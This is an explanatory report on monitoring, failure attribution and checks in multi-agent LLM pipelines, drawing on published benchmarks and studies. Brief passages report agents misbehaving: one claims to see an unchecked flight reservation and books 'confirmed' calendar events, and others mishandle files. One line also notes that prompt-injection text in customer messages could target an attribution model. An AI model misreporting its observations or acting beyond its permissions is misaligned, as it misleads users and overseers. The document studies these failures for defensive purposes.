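Under OpenTelemetry's current conventions, tools don't record message content, such as prompts and responses, unless developers turn this on. An older version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed tools to record it by default if they let developers disable recording. In an example from the database vendor Greptime (2026), one line of code starts tracing for OpenAI's Python library, but recording the prompts and responses takes an additional setting.

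The default protects customers, whose messages may contain personal data, and keeps very long prompts out of monitoring systems. It also leaves out the evidence the engineer needed in the login case. A default trace could include every model call, with its time, model and token count, but not the project manager's requirement or the false description. A company that wants to diagnose this kind of failure has to turn on content capture before the failure happens.

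### Which runs to keep

Many companies keep only a sample of their monitoring data. If a company samples 10% of requests independently, the chance of keeping every request in a five-request run is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If it samples 10% of whole runs instead, it keeps every request in those runs.

In the earlier chain, with 10,000 cases a month and 300 of them wrong, either method stores about 5,000 of the 50,000 monthly requests. Whole-run sampling gives the company about 1,000 complete runs a month, including 30 wrong ones. Independent sampling gives it a complete run about once every ten months and a complete wrong run about once every 28 years. Around 41% of cases leave at least one stored request, but mostly as fragments too incomplete to explain the outcome.

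To sample whole runs, every stage has to record the same runs. The first stage can decide whether to record a run and pass that decision on with the run identifier, or each stage can apply the same rule, such as keeping every run whose randomly generated identifier ends in zero.

Huo and colleagues point out that an agent can fail silently. If a company tries to be more efficient by keeping only runs flagged by a signal such as an error code, a low quality score or a customer complaint, it might delete the trace of a case like the duplicate charge before the customer complains again.

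A better policy keeps all flagged runs and a random share of the rest, but the company then has to correct for the overrepresentation of flagged runs when it estimates the error rate. Suppose it flags 500 of the 10,000 runs, and 60 of those are wrong, as are 240 of the other 9,500. If the company keeps a tenth of the unflagged runs, it has 1,450 traces, of which about 84 are wrong, and the error rate seems to be 5.8%. Counting each unflagged trace ten times gives the true rate of 3%.

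This policy still leaves no trace for nine out of ten unflagged runs, some of which will draw complaints later. The safest solution is to store every run for as long as complaints usually take to arrive, then delete most of the unflagged ones. Even a company that doesn't wait for complaints must keep a run's steps until the run ends, which takes days if the closing stage is waiting for the customer to reply.

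### Finding the faulty step automatically

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and step responsible for a failed run. People can do this by reading traces, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that a run may have hundreds of steps and that finding the decisive one may require expert knowledge. Researchers have therefore tried to automate this, usually by having a language model read the trace.

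Most of them look for the decisive error and use the definition from Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. Let τ be the failed run and τ(i) the run that results if someone corrects step i, leaves the earlier steps alone and lets the later ones happen again. The decisive error is then the earliest step whose correction leads to success:

i\* = min { i : τ(i) succeeds }.

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step i\*.

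Researchers report how often a method finds the right step (step accuracy) and how often it finds the right agent (agent accuracy). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because a method can choose the wrong step and still blame the right agent if that agent acted more than once. In a chain with one agent per stage, agent accuracy is how often a method finds the right stage.

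These tests start from runs that have already failed, a limit that *CatchBench* (2026) notes for the largest test. They don't measure whether a company would have noticed the failure.

#### TraceElephant

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to find out how much a complete trace helps. They collected 380 runs from three systems. CaptainAgent assembles a new team of agents for each task, while Magentic-One uses a fixed team under an orchestrating agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent with programming tools, so the researchers treated its components like separate agents. The tasks came from public benchmarks for research, web browsing and programming.

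Of these runs, 220 failed. Three people experienced in debugging such systems identified the agent and step responsible for each failure. Their independent first answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They then settled the uncertain cases through discussion.

The traces contain the input and output of every step, tool calls and their results, and metadata about the system, such as its design and the agents' prompts and tools. Chen and colleagues gave different parts of this record to an attribution agent based on GPT-4o, which could open individual steps.

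| Available to the attribution agent | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and the ability to re-run steps | 67% | 33% |

Inputs and metadata together improved step accuracy by 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for inputs alone and 2 for metadata alone. A likely reason is that an input is hard to judge without knowing what the agent was supposed to do with it.

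Re-running added less, about six more correct answers among the 220 runs. For up to three suspected steps, the method predicted what a correct output would look like, changed the step's input to help the agent avoid the mistake, and checked the next three steps for improvement. Chen and colleagues didn't let the corrected runs finish, because many failures had causes in the system's design that a single correction wouldn't remove. The method therefore tests whether a correction improves the next three steps, not whether the run would have succeeded.

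For all figures in the table, the attribution agent also had the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests. Without this information, it found the faulty step in 26% of runs with the full trace and 28% with re-running. A company investigating a complaint may or may not have such information, since a complaint sometimes reveals the right outcome and sometimes only that the customer is unhappy.

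The attribution agent was weakest at finding early errors, and this result matters most for chains. In Magentic-One's runs, it found 52% of the decisive errors made in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first third. Early mistakes often looked reasonable until later steps failed. An automatic method may therefore blame the action agent for a mistake made at intake, as the manager did, and a company that counts the method's results over many runs would overestimate how often its later stages fail.

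GPT-4o is an old model, and Chen and colleagues tested no 2026 models, but more recent results don't suggest that a newer model solves the problem. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on two parts of TraceElephant. When Luna judged the steps one after another, it found the faulty one in 29% of CaptainAgent's runs and 16% of Magentic-One's. Luna is OpenAI's cheaper model, however, and a stronger one might do better.

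#### Who&When

Who&When contains 184 failed runs, 126 from teams that CaptainAgent generated automatically and 58 from the hand-built Magentic-One. Its logs leave out the agents' exact inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from such a log in at least 21% of the cases.

Methods from 2026 differ mainly in how they prepare the log for the model that makes the final decision. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to turn the log into a graph, with links that show what a later piece of work took from an earlier one and how it went wrong. A second agent works backwards from a suspicious point, and may move the blame to an earlier step only if the original log confirms the link.

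*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines handoffs between steps. For each step, the method picks up to two earlier steps that the step probably relied on and checks how they were used. In one example, a program correctly reports that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent reads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong town ends up in the answer. A dependency graph would connect the two steps whether or not the agent misread the result, so finding where the error began requires checking how the agent used it.

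*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) separates steps that introduce an error from steps that only pass it on, and also looks for agents stuck in a loop. Jin and colleagues instead train a small network to recognise the faulty step from the internal activations of an open model reading the run.

| Method | Right step, generated systems | Right step, hand-built system |
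|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole log | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, reading the whole log | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Bakish and colleagues, with Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The best results are therefore about 55% for generated systems and 33% for the hand-built one. There are only 58 hand-built runs, and the four specialised methods found between 17 and about 19 of the decisive steps in them, so the methods' order on that part means little. Results differ much more between the two parts than between the methods, partly because the hand-built system's runs are longer. They average about 29 model calls, compared with about 10 for the generated systems, so there are many more steps to confuse with the right one.

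Simply organising the steps can help a model almost as much as an elaborate method. Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without adding or removing any text. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on the generated systems from 20.6% to 48.4%, while Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points. Guo and colleagues got mixed results from using information about which steps depended on which, but their checks on how agents used their sources added 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four groups of runs where they tested them. Analysing all 1,228 runs cost about $1.90 in model fees.

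A method that misses the exact step may still save an engineer time. Bakish and colleagues came within three steps of the decisive error in 84% of the generated systems' runs, although that range covers much of a ten-step run. On TraceElephant's CaptainAgent runs, Jin and colleagues' method ranked the right step first in 36% of cases and in its top five in 78%. Five random guesses would also find a fair share of the errors in runs of this length.

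#### Failures made for testing

*Who&When Pro* (2026) is a much larger benchmark with 12,326 failed runs. Its creators replayed the first part of a successful run exactly and then inserted one failure, so they knew the faulty step without asking experts to find it.

Finding the faulty step looks much easier on these runs. Guo and colleagues found the right step in 80.9% of the Magentic-One runs they tested, compared with 31.0% of Who&When's natural failures in the same system. After training on other runs from the benchmark, Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% on its text tasks.

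An inserted failure interrupts a run that was going well, whereas a natural failure may follow several smaller mistakes. The handoff checks fit this explanation. When Guo and colleagues found that an agent had misused a source, that step was the decisive error in 59.5% of cases with inserted failures in Magentic-One, but only 11.9% of cases on Who&When.

They also found that in 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, the inserted step was the only one whose text differed from a second copy elsewhere in the log. Any method that read the copy could therefore find the step without understanding the failure. They removed the copy before testing. For a company's own failed runs, the results on natural failures are the better guide.

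#### Running the task again

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, borrowed a method from software debugging. They ran each failed task many times and looked for actions from the original run that recurred when the task failed. In one example, failed runs tended to repeat the same poor web search, while successful runs used a better one. The method found the responsible action in 29% of Who&When's cases, more than the earlier methods they compared it with.

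Repeated runs can reveal a pattern that no single trace contains, but they cost more and must be kept separate from the live system. For example, a company can't issue a customer ten real refunds to see which attempts go wrong. It needs to run the attempts on a copy of the system in its earlier state, and the state recorded before each write can also be used to create that copy.

Access to a working environment also helps with the simpler question of whether the agent or the task was at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a judge that could run code and tests agreed with people on software tasks almost as well as people agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.83 versus 0.93). The benefit depended on the model, and weaker judges too often attributed the agent's failures to the task.

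### Why "the faulty step" depends on the definition

Under the Who&When definition, step 1 is the faulty step in the login trace. The run would have succeeded if the authoring agent had kept the line that ends old sessions, and there is no earlier step to correct.

Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If a later agent is responsible for catching a mistake, they blame the step where that agent misses it. By this rule, the faulty step is probably the review at step 5, because the reviewing agent's job was to find bugs and the change could still have been stopped. Someone who wants to know why the review went wrong would choose the description at step 2.

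Each answer suggests a different repair: a better authoring agent, a better reviewer or a check on descriptions. None of the answers is wrong, but a company should decide which question it is asking before it compares agents by how often they are at fault. The choice has financial consequences if different vendors supply the agents.

The two definitions agree more often in a chain where no agent is responsible for checking another. In the duplicate-charge case, both point to intake. But "inevitable" can't be taken literally when agents behave differently from run to run. The action agent might have opened the list of payments on another attempt. The people labelling the runs had to judge what was realistically still possible, which helps explain why they agreed less often on the faulty step than on the agent.

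Correcting a step has a similar problem, because the run might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction. Let q be the chance of success after correcting a step and r the chance of success when the system reruns from that step without the correction. The difference q − r measures how much the correction contributed. If q is 70% and r is 60%, a single corrected run will probably succeed, but the step explains little of the failure. To estimate the difference, engineers have to repeat the run several times with and without the correction.

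Most attribution methods don't run this comparison. Liao and colleagues ask a language model to judge whether a correction would have prevented the failure, and the experts who labelled Who&When also relied on judgement. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the stricter position stated in its title. Until benchmarks meet that standard, some answers they count as wrong may be reasonable alternatives to the official label, so when a method scores 55%, some of the other 45% of its answers may still be useful.

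### Storage, privacy and access

Text takes up little space. One of the failed runs that Ge and colleagues describe has a log of about 16,000 tokens, or roughly 64 kilobytes. If such a run had 20 equally long steps and each step's input repeated everything before it, storing the exact inputs would add about 150,000 tokens. The trace would then be around 0.7 megabytes, and 10,000 runs a month would take up about 7 gigabytes. A company can avoid most of the repetition by storing each passage once and referring to it afterwards. Screenshots, long documents and whole codebases can make traces far larger. Fast searchable storage also costs more than an archive.

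Privacy is a harder problem. A support trace can contain a customer's name, address, payments and complaints, and a code review trace can contain passwords or unreleased software. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this risk by using public tasks and a browser without personal data. They also filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers, and inspected each trace by hand before release. A company recording real customers can't choose only harmless cases or read every trace.

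Automatically removing personal data may also remove evidence of the error. If a filter deletes every address, nobody can see that a bank sent a new card to a customer's old address. The company can instead replace each address with a code, using the same code whenever the same address appears. An engineer can then see that two addresses differ without learning either of them. The company must generate the codes with a secret key, because an outsider could otherwise compute the codes for likely addresses and look for matches. It also has to standardise the addresses first, so that "Street" and "St" don't produce different codes for the same address.

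Customers may have a legal right to have their data deleted, so the company must be able to find every trace that concerns a given person, including copies that engineers have saved as test cases. When traces also record human decisions, including how long each employee looked at a case, they can easily become a tool for monitoring staff.

A complete trace also combines information that the company may have deliberately kept apart. The intake agent may have no access to payments and the action agent no access to old conversations, but anyone who opens the trace can read both. The company could let all engineers see the steps, times, versions and error codes, but restrict message content to people investigating a particular case. The same limits should apply to an attribution model, especially if another company runs it. The model also reads customers' messages, which could contain instructions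 meant to manipulate it, so it should not have permission to change the systems it is investigating.

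## Checks between stages and what they cost

A complete trace can show why a customer didn't get her refund, but only after she has received the refusal. To prevent the refusal, a company needs a check that runs before the next stage begins and can stop the case. Such checks take time and money, and they sometimes stop work that was correct.

### Fixed rules on handed-over data

A program can check handoff data against written rules without using a language model. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes and tests one such program, which belongs to Elina's own company. Maat compares each handoff with a record of what the workflow may do, such as price limits, required fields and approved providers.

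A message can be well formed but still invalid. In a sales example, a pricing agent passes on a 40% discount, although the contract allows only 10%. Every field is present and the arithmetic is right, so a format check would let the next agent send the invoice. Maat stops the handoff because it can compare the discount with the contract.

Elina built six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and corrupted data that the agents would treat as authoritative. Each workflow ran without Maat, with Maat only logging warnings, and with Maat able to stop the run. The 522 runs, 174 in each mode, were scored on a fixed seven-point rubric.

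The first version of the study reported better scores in all six workflows. Elina then found that some of the scoring programs gave full marks for any early stop, so false alarms counted as prevented errors. A manual review of all 94 stops found that 45 had caught planted errors, 13 had caught real errors that nobody had planted, and one was a legitimate escalation. The other 35 were false alarms, which means Maat had wrongly stopped one in five of the 174 runs.

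The table's fourth column excludes runs with a stop that the corrected scoring couldn't connect to a real error. The last column counts those stops as failed work.

| Workflow | Stops | False alarms | Score change without unexplained stops | Score change with unexplained stops as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and invoicing | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
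| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Business process analysis | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

The fourth column overstates Maat's performance because it excludes the runs where Maat did worst. It also counts a justified stop as a full success, even though the workflow delivered nothing and somebody still has to finish the case. The last column slightly understates Maat's performance, since the manual review found a few of the unexplained stops justified. Whether Maat is worth using depends on how much more a wrong invoice costs than an interrupted one.

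Faulty rules and code caused all 35 false alarms. In 22 cases, leftover settings from earlier runs switched Maat to its strictest level, where it required a record of each fact's origin but looked for that record in only one place. In eight, it rejected answers that were correctly empty, such as an empty list of a patient's allergies. In four, it compared a correct refusal of an insurance claim with the amount due on a valid one. A mistake in a fixed rule produces the same wrong verdict every time. Elina has since corrected the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but hasn't yet reported new live runs.

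Maat caught a product listed at three different prices on three marketplaces, and an insurance payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810. It lets through any false statement that breaks no rule. When a retail agent repeatedly counted revenue twice, Maat only logged a warning, because nobody had set the rule against double counting to stop the agent.

The checks need no model calls. When they stopped a workflow for a valid reason, they reduced model costs by 17% to 53% in four workflows, but only because the later agents never ran. The larger expense is writing the rules, testing them on realistic data and updating them when contracts change. Elina recommends starting with warnings only, so that a company can count the false alarms before they interrupt anyone.

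### Structured handoffs and recorded responsibility

Barrak (2025) tested a chain of three agents in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic sees both answers and gives the final one. The tasks were 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and school exam subjects. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the roles in eight combinations.

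Barrak compared a simple chain, in which each agent received the question and the current answer, with a structured chain that had defined roles, a consistent format and a record of every stage's answer. The structured chain scored higher in 17 of the 24 comparisons and lower in five. The largest gain came on the programming questions, where the score for three copies of Claude rose from 61.4% to 97.6%.

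Most of that gain can't come from better handoffs. Claude answered about 96% of the programming questions correctly as the planner, before any handoff, but only 53.5% when it worked alone. Different instructions or a different answer format probably explain the gap. In the three chains that Claude started, the later agents raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Later agents contributed more on the exam questions. As the planner, GPT-4o got 40% of them wrong, but the final answers of the two chains it started were 77% and 91% correct.

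Barrak compares each stage's answer with the correct one and assigns responsibility to the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. The method requires the correct answer, so a company can use it on test cases but not on a new support ticket. It doesn't stop errors by itself, but it can show which model does more good than harm in a given role.

### When a critic makes correct work worse

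Barrak also measured how often an agent repaired a wrong answer from the stage before it and how often it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper describes these rates as covering all experiments, but they match only the exam questions. There, the rates correspond to 179 wrong answers repaired and 30 right answers made wrong. The difference of 149 equals the drop from 377 wrong answers by planners to 228 wrong final answers.

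| Model and role | Answers received | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, executor | 789 | 79 | 2 |
| Gemini, executor | 789 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-4o, executor | 526 | 12 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, critic | 789 | 41 | 7 |
| Gemini, critic | 789 | 21 | 2 |
| Claude, critic | 526 | 16 | 10 |

Barrak concludes that each model suits a particular role, but the models didn't have equal opportunities to repair errors. Claude often worked as the executor after GPT-4o, the weakest planner, so it had more to fix than Gemini did.

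As a critic, Claude corrected 16 of the 68 wrong answers it received (24%) but introduced errors into 10 of the 458 right ones (2.2%). This left a small net gain of six correct answers, which occurred only because there were so many wrong answers to correct.

Let p be the share of work that arrives wrong, r the share of wrong work that a critic repairs, and d the share of correct work that it spoils. The critic helps only if p × r > (1 − p) × d, which is the same as

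p > d / (r + d).

*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives this condition for critics that interrupt an agent during a run. With Claude's rates, the threshold is about 8.5%. If 300 of 10,000 support cases arrive wrong, a critic with these rates would repair about 71 of them and spoil about 212 correct ones, leaving about 441 wrong.

A more accurate critic doesn't necessarily solve this, because even a correct warning can disrupt an agent, and the agent may not recover. *Accurate Failure Prediction* estimates that perfect prediction of failures would have raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 percentage points. Choosing among finished attempts worked better where interruptions did more harm than good.

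An extra critic also adds expense and delay. Barrak's structured chains cost two to three times as much as simple single-model baselines, and median response time rose from about 2 seconds to 20–25 seconds in the slower configurations. These figures include all three agents, so the structured format accounts for only part of the increase.

### Tracking claims across agents

A false statement can pass through several agents in different words. *From Spark to Fire* proposes a program that splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed.

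The program lets a claim through if it follows from confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program returns the message to its author with the evidence and requests a correction. Claims that do neither count as uncertain. The fastest setting passes these on with a warning label, and the strictest checks each one against a knowledge base using GPT-4o mini. A middle setting fully checks only the uncertain claims from agents that summarise, combine or decide.

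The middle setting makes sense because an error's effect depends on where it starts. In two frameworks with a supervising agent, a false statement reached every agent when it was planted with the supervisor, but only 10% to 16% of agents when it was planted with an ordinary worker.

The researchers also inserted false claims into ordinary messages. Without protection, an undisguised false claim reached the final result in 5% to 47% of runs in the framework MetaGPT, depending on the task. With claim tracking, the share was 0% to 4%. In the other frameworks, such claims reached at most 12% of final results even without protection.

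Finding a false claim isn't enough if the next agent still receives it. In a test that switched off blocking and correction, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false claim, hardly more than the 2.2% with no protection at all. Yet these runs used almost five times as many tokens as the unprotected ones. (This test and the cost figures below also include false claims that the researchers had disguised to look credible, so ordinary errors may spread less.)

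Claim tracking is slower than having agents review their own messages. A usable result took an average of 92 seconds with self-review, 150 seconds with claim tracking at its fastest setting, and 218 seconds at its strictest. Token use was about 13,000, 21,000 and 58,000, respectively. The researchers also built their own knowledge base, and a company would have to do the same for its products and policies.

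The method compares statements, so it has trouble detecting omissions. A summary that says a customer wants to cancel doesn't contradict her message, even if it leaves out that the company billed her twice.

### Reading back the state of the system

Some errors can be detected only by a program that checks the affected record. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that said it could see a flight reservation, although it hadn't taken the snapshot that would have shown the page. It then put two events in a real Google calendar, with flight times and the status "confirmed". A check of the reservation would have stopped the agent before it created the events.

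Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, try to prevent duplicate actions, such as a second payment, when a system's response gets lost. Their program waits and reads the record before retrying. It stops if the payment is there, repeats the request if the payment is missing, and waits and reads again if the record is inconclusive.

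The program needs a postcondition, a precise description of what must be true after the action. For an invoice, a new entry must exist with the right invoice number and amount, because a system can fail halfway through a write. A read immediately after a write may also return old data and cause a false alarm, so the program can return "unknown".

In 300 simulated runs with planted timeouts, delays and partial writes, the method significantly reduced duplicate actions, while task success stayed about the same. But the researchers had told the agents in the comparison group to retry without first checking the system. The result shows how dangerous blind retries are, but it is weaker evidence of how much the method would help a company that already handles retries carefully.

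The program also attaches an identifier to each request so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat. In Mansoor and colleagues' design, this identifier depends partly on which agent sends the request and when. If a second agent takes over and repeats a refund, the new request will have a different identifier. A chain should instead derive the identifier from the case and the payment being refunded.

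Checks that run before an agent changes a database can catch other errors. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes programs that read an airline's database to check whether a proposed change follows policy, for example whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation. In τ²-bench's airline tasks, these programs prevented a meaningful share of the failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed and left the database in a wrong state.

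*ToolGate* (2026) also checks results after a call. Of the calls it rejected, 6.3% had returned a success code but no useful content. Such a check could have caught the search for "Vortex Labs" that found no graphics cards because of a space in the name. But Maat's false alarms over patients without allergies show that an empty result can be correct. Searching again in a different way is safer than automatically treating an empty result as an error.

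Each read-back usually costs much less than a model call, but waiting for a slow system can delay the reply. A read-back also doesn't show whether the action was right. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, the record will still show that the refund went through.

### Human approval before irreversible actions

People who are asked to approve every action soon start approving carelessly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking clearly dangerous actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a person. The decision depends on whether somebody can undo the action and how much damage it could do.

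Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts are probably harmless. But in a controlled study, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

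Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Human reviewers rejected only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%.

The study supports a product that Anthropic sells. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a developer may be more careful when a command could delete their company's database. But the fall from 17% to 5% is a warning for any team that has to approve many actions in a row. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

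Real incidents show a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt hadn't given the user enough information. For example, a prompt may show the command that starts a program but not which files the program will delete.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action. It also warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because people may approve out of habit or under pressure to finish.

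A company can also ask a person to approve or reject a whole plan at once, one of the options that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Users may reject many of these plans simply because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a command that follows dozens of others.

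### Which checks would have stopped the two failures

The table applies these checks to the login change that kept old sessions open and to the duplicate charge that an agent treated as a late cancellation.

| Check | Login change | Duplicate charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes, if the rules reject a linked issue that an agent wrote during the same run | Yes, if the rules require a look at the payments before a refusal |
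| Structured handoff | Probably, if it must contain the project manager's requirement | Probably, if it must contain the customer's message |
| Claim tracking | Possibly, if it tests the claim that behaviour hasn't changed | Unlikely, because the summary omits a fact but doesn't contradict her message |
| State read-back after a write | No, because the merge succeeded as intended | No, because the refusal paid out no money and left nothing to check |
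| Human approval | Unlikely, if the person sees only the agents' description | No, because a refusal doesn't count as irreversible |

The most direct check for the login change is to test the running software against the project manager's requirement. A program would log in on two devices, change the password on one and check whether the other is still logged in. This adds a short test to each change in the session code. Rejecting issues written by agents is simpler, but it would also stop many harmless changes in teams that rarely write issues themselves.

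For the duplicate charge, a program could search the customer's payments for two equal amounts before any agent refuses a refund. This adds one lookup per refusal. The search would also flag a customer who deliberately bought a second subscription as a gift, and an employee would need to settle such cases.

Both checks are easy to design after a failure. A company that hasn't seen these failures needs a more general check, such as comparing the original request with the proposed outcome before every merge, refund or refusal. That comparison would probably need a language model, so it would miss some errors and raise some false alarms, but it would still be more likely to catch an error than another review of the summary.

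### Using fewer handoffs

A company can also avoid losses between agents by giving more of the work to one agent. But that agent then has to process more text, and models may make more mistakes as their context grows.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model the trade-off between keeping one agent on a task and handing the work to fresh agents. They define the loss of a step that fails with probability ε as −log(1 − ε), so that losses add across steps. A single agent's loss per step rises as its context grows. A fresh agent starts with a short note and a lower loss per step, but each handoff adds a fixed loss h for information missing from the note. (Ganz and colleagues used "handoff tax" to mean the cost of switching models during a task.) Splitting the work helps when fresh agents avoid more loss than the handoffs add.

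In the simplest version, every step adds k tokens, a handoff note has s tokens, and each extra token raises the loss by λ. If a new agent takes over after every step, splitting wins when the number of steps is greater than

2(h + λs) / (λk).

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with λ = 0.000005, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02, which gives 21.5, so one agent does better up to 21 steps and a chain does better from 22. Even then, a handoff after every step is more often than needed. For a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/(λk)), or between four and five in this example. If a longer context doesn't reduce accuracy, a single agent never does worse than a chain.

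The model was tested on ledgers, where an agent had to update a balance after each transaction and sometimes undo an earlier one. The agents used gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model. In the split version, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions.

| Transactions | Right final balance, one agent | Right final balance, fresh agents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
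| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Anchan and Sen had calculated from separate measurements of the context effect and the handoff loss that splitting would start to help at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 27. They correctly predicted which system would do better at all three lengths tested. They didn't test shorter ledgers, so the results don't confirm where the advantage begins. Even the better system was wrong on most of the longer ledgers.

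The handoff notes were also unusually favourable because the researchers knew exactly what the next agent might need. An entry could refer back at most twelve steps, and each agent was told to pass on the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions. An intake agent in customer support doesn't know which detail will matter later.

This favours a single agent for the duplicate-charge case. The case needs perhaps ten short steps, and an agent with access to the message, policy and payments would have little text to keep in context. Nubank's support agents work this way. Barrak's results on short questions are consistent with this, since the best three-agent chains beat Gemini alone by at most about one point.

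Companies may still have good reasons to split such work. They may not want the agent that reads customers' messages to control payments, and a reviewer who didn't write the code may notice different errors. Fewer handoffs also leave fewer places to inspect the work. A single agent can be wrong by itself, as the invented Cursor policy and Air Canada's false advice show.

### Will stronger models remove the problem?

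Stronger models should make fewer seed errors and lose less information. In AppSci-Bench, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 always passed on the name of the document field, while weaker models often lost it. Models that handle long contexts better would also make it easier to use one agent instead of several, so Anchan and Sen expect a single agent to do better on a growing range of tasks.

But a model can't reliably recover a fact that never reaches it. Anchan and Sen describe an argument critics of multi-agent systems make from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. Let X be what the customer needs, H everything the intake agent saw, and M the summary it wrote. If M depends on X only through H, then I(X; M) ≤ I(X; H), where I measures how much information one variable contains about another. The summary can't contain more information about the customer's need than the original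 material did, and may contain less.

Suppose the policy agent receives the same summary, "refund request after a late cancellation," for 100 tickets. Ninety of the customers did cancel late, but the other ten paid twice. If the agent sees only the summary, even a perfect model can't distinguish the two groups. Its best option is to treat all 100 as late cancellations and get ten wrong.

This limit disappears if the agent can open the list of payments and does so. A stronger model may be more likely to look, although the summary gives it little reason to check. The argument about missing information therefore shows only that a better model can't replace access to the source. A better model with access might succeed. If the customer forgot to mention something and no record contains it, the agent can find out only by asking her.

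Better models would also change which checks are worth running. Elina found that Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected several planted errors before they could do damage. Elina therefore suggests that the model affects how many errors reach Maat, but not Maat's verdict on any given handoff. Nobody appears to have tested this with several models yet, and Elina doesn't predict that weaker models would make every kind of error more often.

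If Elina is right that a stronger model makes fewer errors overall, real errors would become rarer, but faulty rules would still cause false alarms. Maat's 94 stops included 58 real errors and 35 false alarms. With a model that made a fifth as many errors, the same rules would produce about 12 justified stops and still 35 false alarms, so about three in four stops would interrupt correct work. Unless the company improved its rules along with its models, it would eventually be better off removing some checks, starting with those that guard against errors it can easily undo.
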